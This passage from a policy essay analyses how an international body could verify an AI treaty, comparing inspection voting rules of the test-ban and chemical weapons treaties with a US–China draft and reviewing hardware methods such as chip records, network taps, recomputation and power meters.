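Both that draft and the *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* give the head a four-year term, renewable once. A single seven-year term would remove the temptation to please members to win reappointment, though members would have to wait longer to replace a poor head. A ban on seeking another international post while in office would have prevented the conflict of interest that Grossi's UN campaign created.

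Secure tenure doesn't help if a great power refuses to agree on the next appointment. By December 2019, the United States had blocked so many appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body that it had too few judges to hear cases. An AI treaty could let a career deputy take over until members agree on a successor, but a government that liked the deputy would then have a reason to reject every other candidate.

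### Surviving without the largest payer

In 2026 the OPCW had a reserve worth about five weeks of spending, and its largest contributor owed more than the reserve held. If no member paid more than 22 percent of an AI verification body's budget, a reserve of that size would cover the largest contributor's share for a full year. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the body would need a much larger reserve because only Council members pay. If the United States and China split the budget equally, a default by either would remove half of it.

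Penalties for arrears should be automatic, so that members can't excuse their allies, and should begin after one year, as at the CTBTO, instead of two. Losing its vote does little harm to a state whose allies vote the same way, so a stronger penalty would also suspend the debtor's right to demand inspections of others, while leaving its own sites open to inspectors. This would be hard on poor states that fall behind, so the treaty would need an exemption based on national income.

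Income that doesn't depend on members' annual payments would help more. A share of Iraq's oil revenue funded UNMOVIC, and a levy on chip sales could fund an AI verification body. A levy of 0.1 percent on $100 billion of annual sales would raise $100 million a year, roughly the size of the OPCW's budget. But the chipmakers' home governments would have to collect the levy, and any one of them could stop collecting it.

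The test-ban treaty lets a state that pays for its own monitoring stations deduct the cost from its dues, up to half of its annual bill. Copying this provision for AI monitoring equipment would be risky. The verification body would need less cash, but states could end up supplying the devices used to monitor them.

### Intelligence, methods and dissent

Scher and colleagues expect intelligence from governments to be a key source for the body, and they would not give it a spy service of its own. The body would therefore need protection against governments that share intelligence to advance an agenda. It could seek intelligence from several governments, record what each one provided and when, and refuse to find a violation based on intelligence alone. It could also insist on showing the accused state enough of the evidence to answer it, which did not happen when Iran was accused over the "alleged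 studies". Some governments would share less under these conditions. Others could get around the use of several sources by passing the same report through three allied agencies.

Insiders can give the body information that no government controls, at least in principle. The draft by Scher and colleagues cancels confidentiality agreements that would silence whistleblowers and has members offer them asylum. But it requires the body to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. If a Chinese engineer reported a secret training run, the Chinese government could receive the report. The draft protects the engineer's name, but a detailed account might still identify the engineer if few people knew about the run. The sharing rule needs an exception for reports about the government that would receive them.

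Openness about methods makes tampering easier to detect. Besides sharing its data, the test-ban secretariat must give any member its analytical techniques on request. An AI body could publish its methods without publishing a developer's model or code. It would have to keep some test questions secret, because a developer that knew them could train a model to pass. But it could publish a hash of those questions in advance. A hash is a short string that changes if anyone alters the text, so inspectors could later prove that they had not changed the questions. A similar precaution with the list of control samples would have settled the Salisbury dispute over BZ.

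The Douma dispute suggests that each report should include the assessment of anyone who worked on the case and disagreed, along with the secretariat's answer. The accused state would quote the dissent, which is a real drawback, but it would do the same if the dissent leaked. A government could abuse this rule by getting a loyal citizen onto the staff to dissent from every finding against it. An outside reviewer could limit this by admitting only dissents that identify a specific problem in the data or the method.

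### Who can stop an inspection?

Suppose the United States suspects that China is training a prohibited model at a data centre with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The United States asks for an inspection, and China calls the request a pretext for spying. Both countries sit on the verification body's council, where about half of the other members support the request, a fifth oppose it and the rest abstain.

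Under the test-ban treaty, the inspection needs 30 votes in favour from a council of 51, so with 25 members in favour the request fails. Members can block a request by voting no, abstaining or staying away. Blocking it takes 22 members if neither party to the dispute has a seat, but 20 here, because both have seats and the treaty lets them speak but not vote.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* reverses the default, so the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of all 41 members vote within 12 hours to stop it. They may do so only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The two parties again take no part, but opponents still need 31 votes from the remaining 39 members, so any nine members can ensure that the inspection goes ahead by not voting against it. In the example only eight vote against,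 and the inspectors go in.

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China must both approve a challenge inspection, even when one of them is the accused state. Either country could therefore block an inspection of itself.

| | Test-ban treaty | Chemical convention | US–China draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the council does nothing | No inspection | Inspection goes ahead | No inspection |
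| Can the accused state vote? | No | No | Yes, if on the council |
| Votes required | 30 of 51 to start | 31 of 41 to stop | Both members to start |
| Fewest members that can block | 22, or 20 if both parties have seats | 31 | 1 |
| Time for the decision | 96 hours | 12 hours | No limit set |
| Effect of abstaining | Helps the accused | Helps the accuser | Blocks the inspection |
| The disputed data centre | Blocked, with 25 in favour | Inspected, with 8 against | Blocked by China |

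Past votes suggest how much the choice of voting rule matters. The OPCW Council's 2020 decision against Syria had 29 of 41 votes. An inspection with the same support would have gone ahead under either the chemical convention or the test-ban treaty, whose threshold scales to 25 votes on a council of that size. Under a two-power veto, China, which objected to the decision, could have stopped the inspection. The IAEA Board's finding against Iran in June 2025 had 19 of 35 votes. An inspection with that support would have fallen short of the scaled test-ban threshold of 21, but the three votes against would have been far too few to stop it under the chemical convention's rule. Governments might vote differently on an inspection than on a verdict.

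The chemical convention's rule protects inspectors best, but only if some government is willing to request an inspection. When the United States bombed Syrian sites in April 2018, no member had ever requested a challenge inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) cites Paul Walker of the environmental group Green Cross International, who asked why Washington had not tried one first if it had such specific intelligence about the sites. The American think tank FDD (2021) notes that the OPCW's director-general can't ask to investigate a suspicious site on his own authority. Scher and colleagues would partly fill this gap by allowing a case to come before the Council on the basis of analysis by the body's own staff. A stronger rule would let the director-general start an inspection, subject to the same three-quarters vote to stop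 it.

The ban on voting by parties to a dispute doesn't work in a council of two, because excluding the accused would leave the accuser to decide alone. The closest equivalent would be to let an inspection proceed unless both members objected. Each power could then inspect the other at will, up to the draft's cap of 20 inspections a year in any one country, which would limit harassment. To limit abuse, the Chemical Weapons Convention also lets the inspected state shield secrets unrelated to the treaty, and lets its Executive Council consider charging a state for an inspection if that state abused its right to request one.

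A state can still refuse inspectors access after losing a vote, as Iran has done since 2025. The Chemical Weapons Convention discourages refusal by requiring the inspectors' final report to assess how much access they got, and by sending that report to every member.

Delay would be a bigger problem for AI inspections than for chemical ones. Scher and colleagues rate an H100 chip at 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, 10,000 of them would reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 56 hours. The test-ban council has 96 hours to decide on an inspection request, and its inspectors have up to six days from the request to arrive. By then the run would be over, and the developer could have copied the model elsewhere and deleted the original. Soil can hold traces of sarin for weeks, but an idle chip may hold no trace of the run. Inspectors would therefore depend on records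 made by equipment while the chips were running.

### Equipment that rivals could trust

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organization RAND, gives inspectors two tasks. They must check that a developer's declared work is what the developer claims, and that there is no undeclared work at known or hidden data centres. The paper covers the use of thousands of chips for several months, so a 56-hour run would be harder to check.

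Security features inside each chip could record traces of what it computed and sign them with a built-in key, so that inspectors could detect later changes to the records. These records would reveal the most about what a chip had done, but a government would have to trust the company that made the chip, and data centres might have to replace older chips.

Network taps are separate devices that copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work. Some versions would fit existing data centres, but the strongest would need redesigned hardware around the chips.

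A third method is to repeat small parts of a training run. During training, the developer saves the model's weights at regular intervals, records the data used between saves and gives inspectors a hash of each saved file. Inspectors later choose some intervals at random, start from the saved weights and repeat the steps on computers that both sides trust. The result should match the next saved weights. If 1 percent of the intervals are false, checking 300 gives a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of catching at least one. In a run with 100,000 intervals, that is only 0.3 percent of the work. Each side could contribute a secret number to the random draw so that neither controls it.

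Recomputation has two weaknesses. First, the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips, so inspectors have to tolerate small mismatches, which a cheating developer might exploit. According to Baker and colleagues, code and data designed to fool this check are an unsolved problem. Second, inspectors cannot detect undeclared work by repeating declared work. To detect it, they could use power meters to estimate how much computing a site had done and see whether the declared work accounted for all of it.

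These methods only help if neither side can rig the equipment, as American intelligence did when it hid listening devices in UNSCOM's monitoring system. Baker and colleagues want taps that both sides have vetted. The rivals could, for example, build more taps than they need and let each side choose some at random to take apart before installing the rest. Both sides would also need to guard the computers used for recomputation.

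In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 hardware methods in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and found that those a treaty would need most were the least ready. The table combines Ansari's ratings with the judgements of Baker and colleagues on taps and personnel.

| Method | Readiness | Who could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Usable now | Host state, by refusing entry |
| Interviews and whistleblowing | Usable with little preparation | Home government, by intimidating staff |
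| Power meters | Usable now to find large sites, but not to tell what they compute | Host state |
| Locating chips by signal delay | Needs engineering | Chipmaker, or a host that relays signals |
| Network taps | Needs design and testing | Host state, or the builder of the taps |
| Chip-based records | Needs research | Chipmaker or factory |
| Recomputing sampled work | Needs research | Developer, by faking the records |

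Software that recognizes AI training from a data centre's activity may not work against operators who disguise that training. According to Ansari, it has been 95 percent accurate in tests, but nobody has systematically tested it against such operators.

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop meters that count a chip's operations, and that enough data centres would be using them about four years after that. If the companies started at the end of 2026, the meters would come into wide use sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then chip production may have spread to more countries, which would make it harder to require the meters everywhere.

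Dependence on chipmakers is also a political problem. A government can tamper with a few chips in a laboratory but not with thousands. Ansari considers a flaw that a government plants during design or manufacturing more dangerous, because it would spread to the whole production run. China would therefore have reason to doubt records from American-designed chips, and the United States would have the same reason to doubt records from Chinese ones. Ansari's standard requires tampering to leave evidence, not to be impossible. Taps from outside the chip industry would reduce the dependence further.

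The host state controls the building, electricity and staff that monitoring equipment depends on. It could switch off the equipment and blame a fault, as Russia may have done with its radionuclide stations in 2019. An AI treaty could make missing data automatic grounds for an inspection. Hosts would then face some inspections over genuine faults, but they would have a strong reason to keep the equipment running.

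Some proposals would let the same hardware enforce the rules. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) include chips that need a licence to keep working, though they acknowledge that such hardware isn't ready. Whoever issued the licences could shut down another country's AI. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. Verification equipment would be safer still without off switches, because a state that accepts a monitoring tap should not have to fear a shutdown. However, the body would then lose its fastest way to stop a violation.

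### Would the great powers join?

One objection to all these protections is that the United States and China may join only a body they can block. Scher and colleagues accept this and would give each country a veto. Some of the historical record supports their view. Russia tolerated the JIM's investigations only until late 2017, and the US Senate rejected the test-ban treaty even though 22 council members could stop an inspection. But the United States, Russia and China all joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which none of them can stop an inspection alone, though they may have expected that nobody would demand one.

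Whether a veto is worth granting depends partly on what it covers. A veto over findings would let a great power suppress a report about itself. Suppose that once a great power has joined, inspectors would expose its violation 80 percent of the time without this veto and 10 percent with it. The veto would then make exposure more likely overall only if it made the power more than eight times as likely to join. That is impossible if the power had at least a 12.5 percent chance of joining without the veto.

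An AI verification body could let powerful members veto penalties but not findings. The IAEA and the UN Security Council work this way. The Council may do nothing about Iran, but it can't withdraw the finding of the IAEA's Board. Other governments can then respond on their own, for instance by restricting trade. However, a great power may go unpunished under this arrangement, or refuse to accept it because publicity is the penalty it fears most.

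The two powers could also check each other directly, without a central body. Scher and colleagues point to the American–Soviet missile treaties, which left verification to the parties, so neither side had to trust an international secretariat. But third countries would have to decide which government to believe, as they did over Lop Nor, and either side could end the checks on its own. Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last of these treaties, in 2023.

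A veto over inspections would create a further danger under the draft by Scher and colleagues, which allows members to sabotage or bomb AI hardware as a last resort if they have credible evidence of a violation. If China blocked an inspection, the United States would still suspect a violation and could claim a right to act on that suspicion. Without a veto, an inspection might clear the site before anyone attacked it.

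The record therefore favours letting the United States and China each veto joint sanctions, but not inspections or findings. Inspections would go ahead unless both countries objected, and every member would receive the findings. The two countries could also run their own checks on the same data. No source proposes this exact combination, and either government might refuse to let others publish findings against it. In that case, a body on the test-ban model, which gives every member the data and issues no verdict, would be better than one whose verdicts the accused country can suppress.
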